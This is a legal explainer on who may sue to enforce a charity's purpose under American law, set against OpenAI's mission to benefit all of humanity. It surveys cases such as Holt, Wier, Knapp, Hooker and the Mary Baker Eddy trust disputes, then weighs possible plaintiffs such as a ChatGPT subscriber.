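# Why charitable missions that serve all of humanity leave almost no private party able to sue

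## Who can sue when a charity departs from its purpose?

In American law, a charity is an organization or fund that must use its property for a purpose the law accepts as benefiting the public, such as relieving poverty or supporting medical research. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a charitable nonprofit. Its *Our structure* gives the company's mission as ensuring "that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Artificial general intelligence means, roughly, a machine that can do most of the intellectual work people do.

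If OpenAI's directors gave up its mission, or kept it in name only, someone would have to sue before a court could act. Who could sue is a narrower question than whether OpenAI has kept to its mission, and American states had mostly settled it long before AI companies existed. The usual plaintiff is a state's attorney general, its chief legal officer. A few private people close to the charity may also sue. Members of its beneficiary class, the people it exists to help, mostly may not, and suing looks hardest for them when that class includes everyone alive.

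The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, controls OpenAI Group PBC, the business that builds and sells the models. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose charter also names a public benefit its directors must weigh. According to OpenAI, the Foundation and the Group have the same mission, and the Foundation appoints all of the Group's directors and can replace them at any time. When OpenAI completed this arrangement in October 2025, the Foundation held 26 percent of the Group, Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and employees, former employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent. O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* that the Group had taken a first step toward selling shares to the public.

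### Standing and the merits

Standing is the right to have a court hear one's claim. It is separate from the merits, which concern whether the claim is correct. A judge who finds that a plaintiff lacks standing dismisses the case without ruling on the merits, so a charity that openly abandoned its purpose could still defeat a suit brought by someone without standing.

A plaintiff with standing can still lose. In *Musk v. Altman* (2026), a federal court held that Elon Musk, an early donor to OpenAI, had standing to claim that OpenAI had breached a charitable trust. The court then considered separately whether his gifts carried a specific purpose. O'Brien reported that the case later failed because a jury found that Musk had sued too late.

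Under Article III of the US Constitution, plaintiffs in federal court must show a concrete injury of their own. That requirement does not bind state courts, which hear most disputes about charities, but they have their own tests. In California, a plaintiff needs a "legally protectable and tangible interest" in the litigation, according to a decision quoted in Nonprofit Law Blog's *Maintaining Standing*. It is hard to identify such an interest for a person whom the charity only might help.

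### Why a charity needs no beneficiary who can sue

The rule for charities is an exception to the rule for private trusts. In a private trust, a trustee holds property for the benefit of others. If a parent leaves money in trust for two children and the trustee spends it on a boat, the children can sue. If no one could sue, the trustee's promise would be unenforceable and the trustee would in effect own the money.

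In *Morice v Bishop of Durham*, decided in 1804 and affirmed the next year, English judges held that a non-charitable trust must have someone "in whose favour the court can decree performance". Lawyers call this the beneficiary principle. A woman had left the remainder of her estate to the bishop, to spend on such objects of "benevolence and liberality" as he approved. The court thought those words wider than charity, since a generous act need not be a charitable one. The trust was therefore not charitable, and it had nobody who could enforce it, so it failed and the property went to the woman's next of kin.

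The gift would have been valid if she had written "charity" instead. A charitable trust is exempt from the beneficiary principle, and more or less has to be, because it must serve the public or some open-ended part of it. A fund for two named children is a private trust, however kind the motive. The openness that makes a trust charitable therefore also leaves no definite person to enforce it. CALI's *Supervision/Enforcement of Charitable Trusts* states that the beneficiary of a charitable trust, unlike that of a private trust, cannot hold the trustee to his duties in court.

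The attorney general can sue when private parties cannot. Brody, a scholar of nonprofit law, traces this role to the English idea of the sovereign as *parens patriae*, father of the country, which American states inherited. The role covers charitable trusts and charities organized as corporations, including OpenAI's nonprofit. California courts treat a charitable corporation's assets as if a donor had given them in trust for the corporation's declared purpose. In most states, the attorney general must also ensure that a nonprofit's directors and senior managers carry out their duties to it, according to *Charities Regulation 101*, a guide from the National Association of Attorneys General.

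Brody also points out that a charity often serves an indefinite class that its founders, funders and boards have chosen, such as the patients of a hospital or the children of a town, rather than the general public. One cannot list the members of such a class in advance, but one can usually tell who is outside it. No one is outside the class OpenAI serves, because its mission is to benefit all of humanity.

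An outsider who suspects a breach can write to the attorney general. In January 2024, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen (2024) wrote to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, asking him to investigate whether OpenAI's nonprofit had fallen under the control of its own for-profit subsidiary and, if so, to seek the nonprofit's dissolution. The letter cites a California statute that gives the attorney general "primary responsibility" for protecting such a charity's assets. Public Citizen held no office at OpenAI and claimed no property there, so it could do little more than ask the attorney general to act.

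### The permitted plaintiffs

The word "primary" leaves room for others. The most widely cited list of them comes from the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars that publishes summaries of the law called Restatements. These are not statutes, but courts often adopt them. Section 94(2) of the Restatement (Third) of Trusts, which the court quoted in *Musk v. Altman*, allows a suit to enforce a charitable trust "only" by

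- the attorney general or another appropriate public officer;
- a co-trustee or a successor trustee;
- a settlor, meaning the person who created the trust by giving property for a stated purpose;
- another person with "a special interest in the enforcement of the trust".

A beneficiary can qualify to sue only under the last of these, which requires a stake that sets the person apart from the general public. Courts have developed several tests for such a stake.

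California also has a statute, which covers the state's nonprofit public benefit corporations, its standard form of incorporated charity. Under the California Legislature's *Corporations Code section 5142*, the following may sue to stop, correct or obtain damages for a breach of a charitable trust:

- the corporation itself, or a member suing in its name;
- an officer of the corporation;
- a director;
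- a person with "a reversionary, contractual, or property interest" in the assets (a reversionary interest is a right to get property back if some condition fails);
- the attorney general, or anyone to whom the attorney general grants relator status.

A relator is a private person the attorney general allows to sue in the state's name. The attorney general can enforce a charity's purpose "either directly or by granting an individual relator status" (California Court of Appeal, 2021), but can also decline to do either.

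Anyone who sues without that permission must notify the attorney general, who may join the case. A court may cancel a contract under section 5142 only if every party to it is before the court, canceling is fair, and nobody has given value under it in good faith without actual notice of the restriction on the charity's assets. This limit could matter nearly as much as standing for a charity whose main asset is a stake in a heavily financed company, because the investors' contracts might survive even if a plaintiff proves a breach.

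California's list does not include beneficiaries as such. A beneficiary might qualify through a contract with the charity or a claim on its property, but a person whose only connection to OpenAI is that its technology should benefit them has neither. But the list omits the Restatement's word "only", and California courts have continued to apply the special-interest rule since the Legislature wrote the list (see the decisions collected in *Musk v. Altman*). A special interest therefore remains a beneficiary's most likely basis for standing in California.

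### Delaware

OpenAI's founders based the nonprofit in San Francisco but incorporated it in Delaware, where judges have stated a stricter rule in a case that resembles OpenAI's. Howard Hughes, the businessman and aviator, founded the Howard Hughes Medical Institute in 1953 as a Delaware charity to advance human knowledge and apply it to "the improvement of the lot of mankind". He controlled it as sole trustee and died in 1976 without naming a successor. Delaware's attorney general then sued over who should run the institute, as did William Lummis, who administered Hughes's estate in Delaware. The institute accepted that the attorney general could bring the case but asked the court to remove Lummis from it.

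In *Wier v. Howard Hughes Medical Institute*, Marvel (1979) wrote that the attorney general "has the exclusive power to bring actions to enforce charitable trusts", and that suits by other interested people would probably lead to confusion and vexatious litigation. He borrowed his reasoning from a treatise on trusts. The people a charity affects usually belong to "a large and shifting class of the public", and often none of them can prove they will receive anything. If any of them could sue, the trustees might face one unreasonable suit after another.

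Lummis claimed through the founder, not as a beneficiary, so what Marvel wrote about beneficiaries went further than the dispute required. Marvel's argument also didn't depend on the breadth of the institute's purpose, and he would presumably have dismissed Lummis even if Hughes had founded a clinic for one county. On this view, a beneficiary of OpenAI cannot sue in Delaware for the same reason that a beneficiary of almost any other charity cannot, and the words "all of humanity" make the position no worse.

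"Exclusive" also needs a narrow reading. Marvel's rule concerns suits to enforce a charity's purpose, and private parties do bring other matters about charities to Delaware's courts. In an April 2026 case, a woman asked a judge to confirm her election as sole director of a foundation, and the attorney general objected only to the date from which it should count (Delaware Courts, 2026). The state's supreme court explained in *Trustees of New Castle Common v. Gordy* that the attorney general is usually a necessary party to any suit about the existence or administration of a charitable trust.

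### Holt and the minority trustees

California's Supreme Court had reached the opposite conclusion fifteen years before *Wier*. The College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons had trained osteopaths since 1914 and held more than $1.5 million in assets. Osteopathy was then a separate branch of the medical profession, with its own schools and an emphasis on the musculoskeletal system and treatment by hand. In 1961 the college's trustees resolved to drop "osteopathic" from its name and seek accreditation as an ordinary medical school, as the state's medical and osteopathic associations had agreed. Three trustees sued the other 23 to stop them.

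In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians & Surgeons*, three trustees sued over a plan that the attorney general had reviewed and decided not to act on. He had not made them relators, and he argued that only he could bring the case. The trial court dismissed it, but the California Supreme Court reversed in an opinion by Traynor (1964) that four justices joined.

Traynor's reasons were mostly practical. A charity's beneficiaries are "ordinarily indefinite" and cannot protect themselves. The attorney general may never hear of misconduct, may know too little about the charity to see its effect, and has enough other duties that he may sue only when the harm to the public is serious. A trustee is inside the charity and learns of a breach early. A trustee's suit also does not reduce the attorney general's authority, since he must be a party to it. Traynor added an argument from private trusts,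 where one trustee may sue another even though the beneficiaries could sue for themselves. He reasoned that the case for allowing such a suit is stronger when the beneficiaries cannot sue.

Traynor took his example from the attorney general's own pleading, which said the office had declined to act because the changes "would not be detrimental to the public interest". He held that this was the wrong test, because a charity must use its assets for the purpose for which it received them, even if another use would also be good for the public. The mistake is easy to see at a college of osteopathy but would be harder to see at OpenAI, whose purpose is to benefit humanity. An official who asks whether a change at such a charity serves the public interest is asking very nearly the right question, so a private plaintiff would have less to correct.

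In *Holt*, Traynor took seriously the objection that letting more people sue would invite "harassing litigation", but answered that it hardly applies to trustees, who are "few in number" and have the job of running the charity. He didn't say whose suits he had in mind, but the court in *Musk v. Altman* took his main concern to be "lawsuits from the general public". That interpretation goes beyond what he wrote but is probably fair, because the small number of trustees is reassuring only if the danger is too many plaintiffs. If so, *Holt* helps a dissenting director but is of little use to a person who sues simply as a member of humanity.

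After deciding who could sue, Traynor considered the merits only far enough to hold that the allegations, if true, would amount to a breach. Whether the new curriculum would really displace osteopathy was a question for trial.

Justice McComb dissented, arguing that the Legislature had given the power to sue to the attorney general alone and had not corrected a 1954 appeals court decision that read the law that way. The present section 5142 gives directors the right to sue, which Guerrero (2023) restated for a unanimous court in *Turner v. Victoria*. The section leaves open how far the rest of Traynor's reasoning goes. Traynor found no policy against suits by "other responsible individuals" and endorsed the rule that a person with a sufficient special interest may sue. He did not define that interest, because three sitting trustees plainly had one.

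## How do courts decide that a beneficiary has a special interest?

Traynor did not define "special interest", so later judges have had to decide when someone who holds no office in a charity has one. They start from the rule that a possible beneficiary ordinarily cannot sue.

Comment g to section 94 of the Restatement, which the California Court of Appeal quoted in *The Autonomous Region of Narcotics Anonymous v. Narcotics Anonymous World Services, Inc* (2022), explains the exception with examples. In one, a trust pays the salary of the pastor of a particular church, and both the pastor and the church may sue. In another, a trust contributes to the medical costs of "needy residents" of a small town, and ordinarily any "reasonably qualified member of the community" may enforce it on behalf of the rest. The pastor's case is easy because the money can go to only one person. The resident's case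 is harder because the trust names nobody, and the resident who sues may never have received money from it. The resident can sue as a member of a "reasonably limited" group, and most of the difficulty lies in deciding which groups meet that description.

Judges look at who belongs to the class of beneficiaries, how clearly the class is defined and how many people it includes. They also compare the plaintiff's stake with the public's and consider what the plaintiff wants the court to stop or order. They rarely work through all these factors in order, and they sometimes skip one.

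### What the limits are for

In *Hooker v. Edes Home* (1990), the District of Columbia Court of Appeals cited the "large and constantly shifting" class and the burden of repeated suits, much as Marvel had in *Wier*. Courts in Arizona and New Hampshire have since quoted *Hooker*'s reasoning. A charity pays for its lawyers and its work from the same fund. Utah's Supreme Court reasoned, in a passage the California Court of Appeal quoted, that the more people a court allows "to meddle with charitable trust management decisions", the more of that fund will be spent on litigation.

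In *Holt*, Traynor cited Kenneth Karst, a law professor who wrote in 1960 that charities need protection from "meddlesome individuals" with no interest in them "except as members of the public". This citation supports the federal court's reading, in *Musk v. Altman*, of Traynor's worry about harassing suits.

Charities do sometimes face repeated suits over the same allegations. John C. Lincoln set up a foundation in Arizona to teach the ideas of Henry George, a nineteenth-century economist who wanted to replace all taxes with a single tax on the rent of land. In 1999 a group of George's admirers sued, alleging that the foundation was funding organizations that did not follow George. A judge dismissed the case because the plaintiffs had no special interest. They filed an almost identical petition in 2001, and in 2002 a New York school that taught George's ideas filed another with essentially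 the same allegations. The Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the dismissal of both petitions in *Robert Schalkenbach Foundation v. Lincoln Foundation, Inc* (2004). The foundation had to respond to three petitions, and no court decided whether the allegations were true.

Separate suits could also end in conflicting orders, with one judge telling trustees to keep a building and another telling them to sell it. None of these courts gives that as a reason for limiting standing. Judges can sometimes avoid this by joining the cases, as the trial court did in *Hooker*, where three proceedings about the same house were pending at once.

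Comment g balances these concerns against society's interest in honoring donors' reasonable expectations and the limits on attorneys general that Traynor had described. The special-interest rule is therefore a compromise, and courts have been willing to narrow or relax it when the reasons on one side of it do not apply. In the Narcotics Anonymous case, a group describing itself as a region of the fellowship sued the company that holds the fellowship's literature in trust. The California Court of Appeal refused to hear the suit because the fellowship as a whole had kept the power to revoke the trust. The court reasoned that a founder who can end a trust at will can supervise it without help from beneficiaries. The group had also failed to explain how it could belong to a class "few in number" when the fellowship has hundreds of thousands of members around the world.

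### Employees of Joseph Knapp's companies

In New York, the compromise led to the opposite result. Joseph P. Knapp had interests in printing and publishing companies, and in 1923 the state legislature created the Knapp Foundation to help past, present and future employees of those companies and their successors, as well as the employees' families. The foundation usually helped by making loans. From 1927, the trustees could also spend income that the employees did not need on other good causes.

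By the early 1980s, the trustees had received only one application from an employee since 1978. The foundation also had to pay federal tax on its income because it existed chiefly for employees. The trustees decided to dissolve it and give its assets to another Knapp foundation they ran in North Carolina, which was exempt from tax but gave nothing to individuals. In 1983 they amended the charter to permit the transfer. The attorney general did not object, and a judge approved the amendment. The foundation transferred $700,000 and kept $211,000.

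Alco Gravure, which claimed to be a successor to one of Knapp's companies, sued with two of its employees to have the amendment declared invalid and to stop the transfer and the dissolution. Meyer (1985), writing for New York's highest court in *Alco Gravure, Inc. v. Knapp Foundation*, held that all three could sue. He accepted that possible beneficiaries generally cannot sue, but found an exception where a group has a special interest in a charity's funds, as when the group is "sharply defined and limited in number" and its members are "entitled to a preference" in receiving the funds.

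The employees had a preference because the charter put them ahead of every other cause the trustees might favor. Their class was also clearly defined, since membership depended on whether a person had worked for one of the companies. Meyer did not say how large the class was, and could hardly have done so, because it included anyone the companies or their successors might employ "at any time in the future". He seems to have meant that the charter limited who belonged to the class, not that the class was small.

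He then decided that the usual reasons for keeping beneficiaries out did not apply. Those reasons concern people who have no tangible stake and sue without investigating first. The two employees were objecting to "the complete elimination" of their preferred position, not trying to supervise the trustees' daily management of the foundation. A foundation can dissolve only once, so a suit about its dissolution is unlikely to lead to others.

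Meyer also held that the trustees could not change the foundation's purpose simply by amending its charter. A judge first had to apply the state's version of cy pres, the doctrine that lets a court redirect charitable property when its original purpose has become impossible or impracticable. Meyer did not decide whether a judge applying that doctrine should approve the change, and he required the plaintiffs to notify the attorney general before going on. Even so, private plaintiffs had exposed a legal error in a change the attorney general had not objected to.

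Alco Gravure had first sued the same foundation on its own in New Jersey, seeking the same relief, but the courts there dismissed its case for lack of standing. New York's judges held that the dismissal did not bind them and that the company had standing.

### Widows of Georgetown

The employees in *Knapp* had a written preference as beneficiaries. The plaintiffs in *Hooker* had a weaker basis for claiming a special interest, because their charity's trustees could turn any of them away.

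In 1905, Margaret Edes left money for a free home for "aged and indigent Widows" in the Georgetown section of Washington. Congress chartered the home the next year and allowed its trustees to choose among qualified applicants. The trustees ran an 18-room boarding house that apparently never filled. In 1986, citing rising costs and a lack of interest, they resolved to close it and move its assets to the Washington Home for Incurables, which cared for chronically and terminally ill people. They found a buyer for the house at $1.2 million.

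Four women who had never lived in the home sued in 1989, on behalf of themselves and everyone else who was eligible. They alleged that the trustees had kept the home "a well-hidden secret", had refused to consider applications, and would breach the charter by closing and selling the home. The trial judge held that meeting the entry conditions gave them no special interest, because the trustees had discretion to refuse them a room. The District of Columbia Court of Appeals reversed that ruling.

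The court began with the documents that defined the class. Under the will and charter, a resident had to be female, poor, elderly and widowed. The trustees' own by-laws also required good health and five years' residence in Georgetown, though the trustees could waive the residence rule. The trustees argued that the class was still limitless because any woman might one day become poor and widowed, but the court looked at who qualified now. It also noted that the trustees had justified closing the home by complaining that too few such widows applied, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the class had no limit.

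The class was defined clearly enough to exclude one of the plaintiffs, Marie Haentiens, who admitted that she was not a widow and so could not be a beneficiary. Mary Hooker was a healthy 60-year-old widow with an income of $4,596 a year, and she had lived in the District for 31 years. The court found that she belonged to the class, and one qualified member was enough for the case to proceed.

The plaintiffs had put the size of the class "in the hundreds, if not the thousands". The court gave no estimate of its own but still treated the class as limited.

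The court was clearer about the stake. A qualifying widow might get a room and the company of other widows, while other Washington residents benefited only indirectly from living in a city that housed these women. The trustees wanted to limit standing to women already living in the house, but that rule would have let them outlast anyone who could sue them by admitting no one new and waiting for the residents to die or leave. They had stopped processing applications, and of the two residents who had sued earlier, one had died and the other had left because of illness.

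A small class can still produce a stream of lawsuits if its members keep changing and each may contest every decision. The court therefore added a condition about what potential beneficiaries may challenge. It contrasted Hooker's case with *Kania v. Chatham*, in which a student sued in North Carolina after failing to win a scholarship. Any of the roughly 930 unsuccessful nominees could have made the same complaint about the trustees' judgment. Hooker was challenging a decision about whether a home for healthy women should become part of a nursing home, which affected every eligible widow and which the trustees were unlikely to face again. The court expressed no view on whether Edes's will allowed the change.

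On this reasoning, Hooker could sue over the closure of the house, but presumably could not have sued if the trustees had given the last room to another widow, even though her age, her poverty and her place in the class would have been the same. A potential beneficiary therefore has a special interest in some disputes over a charity and not in others, so it is a little misleading to speak of a person having a special interest in the charity itself.

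### The five factors

In 1993 Mary Grace Blasko, Curt Crossley and David Lloyd surveyed the cases in a law review article, *Standing to Sue in the Charitable Sector*, and found that judges were influenced by more than the class and the kind of dispute. They identified five factors:

- how extraordinary the acts complained of and the remedy sought are;
- whether there is fraud or other misconduct;
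- whether the attorney general is available and effective;
- the nature of the class and its relationship to the charity;
- the particular facts, including whether it is socially desirable to let the plaintiff sue.

Only the fourth factor is mainly about the plaintiff. The others concern how badly a lawsuit is needed and how much trouble it would cause. In practice, then, a finding of "special interest" partly reflects the judge's view that the lawsuit is worth having.

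Blasko and her co-authors thought that any one factor could be enough by itself, and that a court should balance them when several were present. Courts that adopted the list have been stricter. The Arizona Court of Appeals put most weight on the class, the remedy and the attorney general. It gave allegations of fraud "little, if any, weight", because any plaintiff can make them, and presumed that the attorney general would deal with real wrongdoing. Discounting the allegations is sensible, since otherwise plaintiffs could get into court by pleading the most lurid facts available. The presumption about the attorney general is more questionable. Arizona's attorney general had declined to act against the Lincoln Foundation, and the court accepted the refusal because the plaintiffs had produced no evidence of a conflict of interest or of ineffectiveness, which people outside a government office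 seldom have.

New Hampshire adopted the factors in a dispute over the estate of Mary Baker Eddy, the founder of Christian Science. Eddy died in 1910 and left most of her property in trust to repair the Mother Church, the church's headquarters in Boston, and to promote the religion. The Mother Church's directors are also the trustees, so they decide how much money their own church gets. In the early 1990s the state investigated a $5 million loan from the trust to the church for a television venture that failed. Years later a branch church in Melbourne, Australia, complained that some $26 million had gone to the Mother Church, and asked for an independent trustee.

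In *In re Trust of Mary Baker Eddy* (2019), the New Hampshire Supreme Court weighed all five factors and denied the Melbourne church standing. Appointing an independent trustee would affect the daily running of the trust, which counted against the church. The trustees' conduct might amount to misconduct but not to fraud or bad faith, so that factor was neutral. The court also saw no "egregious wrong" that would otherwise go uncorrected. The church said it was one of 1,400 branches with a unique tie to the Mother Church. But a plaintiff cannot define the class more narrowly than the founder did, and Eddy, whose will spoke of promoting a religion, meant to benefit more than the branches.

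The opinion is weakest in its treatment of the attorney general. The court conceded that state oversight of the trust had been "mixed and arguably deficient", but found that the official in charge was now active and had a plan to review the trustees' payments. That official had not responded to the Melbourne church's concerns until the church went to court and a judge scheduled a hearing on whether it could sue. If the church's attempt to sue prompted the official to act, it also weakened the church's case for standing.

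The trustees had asked for a stricter test, which the American Law Institute approved in 2017 and which uses similar factors but requires a plaintiff to satisfy every one. The choice of test matters most for people in broad classes of beneficiaries. A poorly defined class is enough to defeat their claim to a special interest under the stricter test, but under a balancing test, an absent attorney general or a flagrant breach might in principle make up for it.

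New Hampshire adopted a five-factor balancing test but has since applied it narrowly. Robert Keeler left Dartmouth College money in his will for a golf course. Dartmouth later closed the course and asked a court to let it spend the remaining money on other golf facilities. Keeler's estate and a foundation bearing his name relied on the five factors when they tried to join the case. In *In re Robert T. Keeler Maintenance Fund* (2023), the New Hampshire Supreme Court declined to apply the factors, partly because the dispute concerned a completed gift rather than a continuing trust.

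### Large classes and classes that nobody can list

The phrase "large and constantly shifting" combines two objections that judges tend to treat as one. Too many people could sue if the class is large, and nobody can list its members if they keep changing. A class can have either feature without the other, and the two affect a plaintiff's chances differently.

Suppose a charity runs a home with 50 residents and plans to close it. Each resident stands to lose a place there, and the possible plaintiffs are few and easy to identify. After *Hooker*, a resident who sued over the closure would have a strong argument that they have a special interest.

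If a charity serves a university with 50,000 students, its beneficiaries are as easy to identify as the residents of the home, because the registrar has all their names. The remaining obstacles are the number of possible suits and the slight effect that most decisions have on each student. Colorado Lawyer's *Herbst v. University of Colorado Foundation* (2022) summarizes a case about a charity that invests donations for the University of Colorado. The plaintiffs included two of the university's graduates. Faegre Drinker's *Colorado Court Reaffirms UPMIFA's Standing Requirements* explains that an intended beneficiary must have an "individualized or distinct interest" in the investment decisions. The plaintiffs had asked for $1 billion for themselves and the rest of their class, which would not have eased concerns about allowing students to sue. A student would have a better case against a plan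 to close the university, since the closure would happen once and would affect everyone enrolled.

Nobody could list the beneficiaries of a charity for all patients with a certain disease, because some do not yet know they are ill and others will fall ill next year. But a doctor can usually say whether a particular plaintiff has the disease, so the class has a clear test for membership. The same was true of Edes's widows. No one had a register of poor, healthy widows in Georgetown, yet a judge could tell that Hooker was one and Haentiens was not. The District of Columbia Court of Appeals called such people "identifiable (but not identified)".

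Older courts often turned away potential beneficiaries, even when there were few of them. In 1927 Connecticut's highest court refused to let 110 teachers appeal a ruling on the accounts of a trust for white, Protestant, female teachers in one county. *Hooker* rejected that approach, so under its reasoning a patient should no longer be turned away just because there is no list of beneficiaries. A patient with a rare disease is in much the same position as Mary Hooker if the charity plans to abandon research into that disease altogether. A patient with diabetes can also prove membership in the class, but it has millions of other members, so the objection that the class is too large applies in full.

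A court can limit the number of lawsuits by allowing one member of a class to sue for all, and by hearing only challenges to one-time decisions. Neither step helps if the class has no boundary. If a fund exists for "people in distress", a judge cannot say whom the plaintiff represents, or who else might sue later under a different definition of distress.

The Arizona Court of Appeals came closest to separating these ideas. It gave less weight to the number of people in a class than to whether the class is manageable, whether people can easily enter it, and whether the plaintiff has a direct interest in what the charity does. The New York school in that case had been on the Lincoln Foundation's list of beneficiaries from 1969 to 1992 and had received substantial help from the 1950s through the 1970s. The court called it "a closer case" than the other admirers of Henry George, but held that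 its special interest had lapsed more than ten years earlier. That left the school among George's followers in general, and the court noted that nobody had shown how many followers there were or how hard it was to become one. It is probably easy, since a person can join by reading George and agreeing with him, whereas people can't readily choose to join a class of poor, elderly widows.

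## Does a purpose as wide as humanity shut out every beneficiary?

Mary Hooker could sue because she was a poor, elderly widow and most people are not. Someone who sues OpenAI as a member of humanity has no smaller group to point to. That suggests an argument that no beneficiary can ever enforce OpenAI's purpose:

1. A beneficiary may sue to enforce a charity's purpose only if they have a stake in it that the general public does not share.
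2. A beneficiary's stake can come only from the wording of the purpose.
3. OpenAI's purpose is to benefit all of humanity, and its wording puts nobody ahead of anybody else.
4. Therefore no beneficiary of OpenAI has a stake that the public does not share, and none may sue.

The first step is the special-interest rule. Missouri's Supreme Court stated it similarly in a passage that the New Hampshire Supreme Court quoted. It held that a person may have standing if the trust gives them more than the benefit "to which members of the public in general are entitled".

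OpenAI's charter supports the third step. In a motion asking the court to reject Musk's claims without a trial, OpenAI (2025) quoted two versions of its certificate of incorporation. The original, from December 2015, committed the nonprofit to funding the research, development and distribution of AI technology that "will benefit the public". Since April 2020, the stated purpose has been to ensure that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity". The newer wording covers more people but doesn't make it harder for a beneficiary to sue, because someone who claims only to be a member of "the public" already fails the test.

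The employees in *Knapp* had a preference because the foundation's charter gave them one. OpenAI's charter gives nobody a preference, even though advanced AI would surely help some people far more than others, just as a vaccine can benefit everyone but not equally.

The breadth of OpenAI's purpose helps a plaintiff in two ways. First, a judge would not have to decide who belongs to the class, because everyone does. Second, it helps meet an objection in the treatise that Marvel relied on in *Wier*, that a possible beneficiary often cannot prove they will receive anything. Taken literally, "all of humanity" means that OpenAI fails in its purpose if it leaves anyone out, so every living person can say that the charity exists to benefit them in particular. But the objection that too many people could sue remains, and no charity could have a larger class.

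That leaves the second step, which is the weakest.

### Decisions that seem to turn on breadth

The number of possible beneficiaries did not decide any of the three cases that appear to support the argument. In each, someone tried to sue a charity with a very wide purpose or a very large following, and lost.

In 1993 two lifelong members of Christian Science's Mother Church sued its directors over the church's television ventures. The church had put more than $60 million into a Boston-area station, and a cable channel it launched in May 1991 lost more than $30 million and stopped broadcasting within a year. The members alleged that the directors had broken the rules Mary Baker Eddy laid down for the church and its publishing arm. A trial judge let the suit proceed because the members' connection to the church was "separate and distinct from any member of the public".

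In *Elizabeth A. Weaver & another vs. Harvey W. Wood & others* (1997), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court ordered the judge to dismiss the case. The justices agreed that members stand in a different relation to the church from strangers, but held that membership alone does not let a person sue over mismanagement. They had let private plaintiffs sue a charity only when it had denied them a personal right, such as a vote. Eddy gave members no vote. Her deeds and will also named no individual members as beneficiaries, since her aim was to promote a religion. The court wrote that the members might be beneficiaries "in a religious or theological sense", but not in a legal one.

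*Weaver* weakens the position of OpenAI's beneficiaries, but the size of humanity is not the reason, since a church with forty members and the same deeds would presumably have won too. Under the decision, a plaintiff in Massachusetts can differ from the public and still lose, so a plaintiff there must prove more than the first step of the argument requires. The decision also gives the second step some support, because the justices looked for the members' rights in the documents Eddy had written.

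In the Narcotics Anonymous case, the California Court of Appeal held that the group could not sue because the trust was revocable. It then added that allowing "every subset of the Fellowship's worldwide membership" to sue would "open the door wide". Joining the fellowship takes only "a desire to stop using", so the court had reason to worry about how many groups might follow. Because the decision did not depend on this remark, a later court need not treat it as binding, though a California judge would probably take it seriously.

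The court's main reason, however, favors OpenAI's beneficiaries. The court wrote that with an irrevocable trust "the stage is set for abuse", because the founder has gone. Donors to a charity like OpenAI ordinarily cannot take their gifts back, so the charity is closer to the trusts that the court thought needed outside enforcement.

Of the three charities, Howard Hughes's institute had the purpose most like OpenAI's, but *Wier* was not decided on breadth either. In *Oberly v. Howard Hughes Medical Institute*, another Delaware judge attributed the *Wier* ruling to the attorney general's exclusive power to sue. The treatise passage that Marvel quoted even implies that breadth makes no difference, because with any charity "it is the public at large which benefits".

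A New Hampshire rule gives the argument better support. Under that rule, a plaintiff cannot define the class of beneficiaries more narrowly than the founder did. OpenAI's charter defines the class as everyone, so a plaintiff who says that the real beneficiaries are programmers, or people whose jobs are at risk, is defining it more narrowly than the charter does.

### Can a stake come from anything besides the wording?

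A private party's right to sue can come from a promise. The Arizona Court of Appeals described a 2004 Iowa case in which a trust agreed to help pay for a nonprofit's citizen center and then withdrew the money. The nonprofit could challenge the withdrawal, apparently because of the agreement rather than the trust's general purpose. So the second step of the argument is false as stated.

A California decision from 1970, *Veterans' Industries v. Lynch*, goes a little further. According to the Arizona court's summary, the California judges asked whether the party would "gain or lose by the direct effect of the judgment". A person might well gain or lose from a ruling without being mentioned in any charter. The party in that case, a branch of a national organization whose members might have benefited from the trust, lost because its interest was not direct enough.

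But being affected by a charity is not enough to sue. In *Pollock v. Peterson*, a Delaware case from the same year, people who owned land next to a charitable trust's property objected to what the trust planned to do with it. The court held that they could not sue, even though they had more at stake in the plan than the public did. Their complaint was about living next to the charity, not about losing something it existed to provide. In Georgia, university teachers who were eligible for an endowed chair could not challenge the choice of someone else, although they were a much smaller group than the public.

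Someone whose stake comes from a promise or a personal right can usually sue only over that promise or right, and this further limit matters more to OpenAI's critics than the size of humanity does. The Iowa nonprofit could contest the loss of its own funding, but not how the trustees ran the trust or their decision to build a separate community center in the town. Massachusetts judges applied the same limit in a 1981 case that *Weaver* relied on. People barred from voting in a community center's annual election could sue over the vote, but not over the center's alleged mismanagement and improper borrowing.

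A more accurate second step would therefore be that a plaintiff's stake may come from the charity's dealings with them as well as from its charter, but that a stake based on dealings rarely extends to the charity's whole purpose. The argument from breadth then no longer proves that nobody can sue. It leaves open the practical question of whether anyone's dealings with OpenAI are close enough to its purpose.

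### Seven possible plaintiffs

Suppose the OpenAI Foundation's directors agree to sell their power to appoint and remove the directors of OpenAI Group PBC. The attorneys general of California and Delaware decline to object, and someone asks a California state court to stop the sale. These facts are about as favorable to a private plaintiff as any could be. The sale would happen only once and would end the charity's control over the business meant to carry out its mission, so it is more like the dissolution in *Knapp* than a dispute over daily management. The plaintiff's own stake remains in doubt. No court has ruled on a suit like this by any of the seven plaintiffs below, so the answers are predictions from cases about other charities.

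Most of these plaintiffs would first face two arguments that OpenAI used against Musk. One was that section 5142, California's list of permitted plaintiffs, covers only charities organized under California law, and OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation. OpenAI said no court had ever applied the section to a corporation from another state. If the section is limited in this way, a plaintiff with a "contractual" interest in the charity's assets cannot use it and has to rely on the common law of trusts, as the judge in *Musk v. Altman* allowed Musk to do.

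OpenAI's other argument was that the common law also requires a "definite interest in the property". It took the phrase from a sentence in *Holt* that gives three examples of people who have such an interest: a trustee, a "cestui", and someone with a right to get the property back. OpenAI's own lawyers explained "cestui" as a beneficiary, which a plaintiff would no doubt cite. But the sentence can hardly cover every possible beneficiary, because that would make the special-interest rule unnecessary.

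A ChatGPT subscriber pays OpenAI every month under a contract for the use of a product. The contract gives the subscriber no claim on the Foundation's assets and no say in who controls the Group. Anyone can also become a subscriber in a few minutes, and the Arizona court counted ease of entry against a class. In a Connecticut case that CALI reprints, students, alumni donors and an heir sued Yale and argued that they should be able to represent the beneficiaries because the attorney general had chosen to stay out. The court held that they had no standing, even though students have a closer tie to a university than subscribers have to OpenAI. A subscriber would very probably lose too, but could still bring a separate suit over a wrongful charge.

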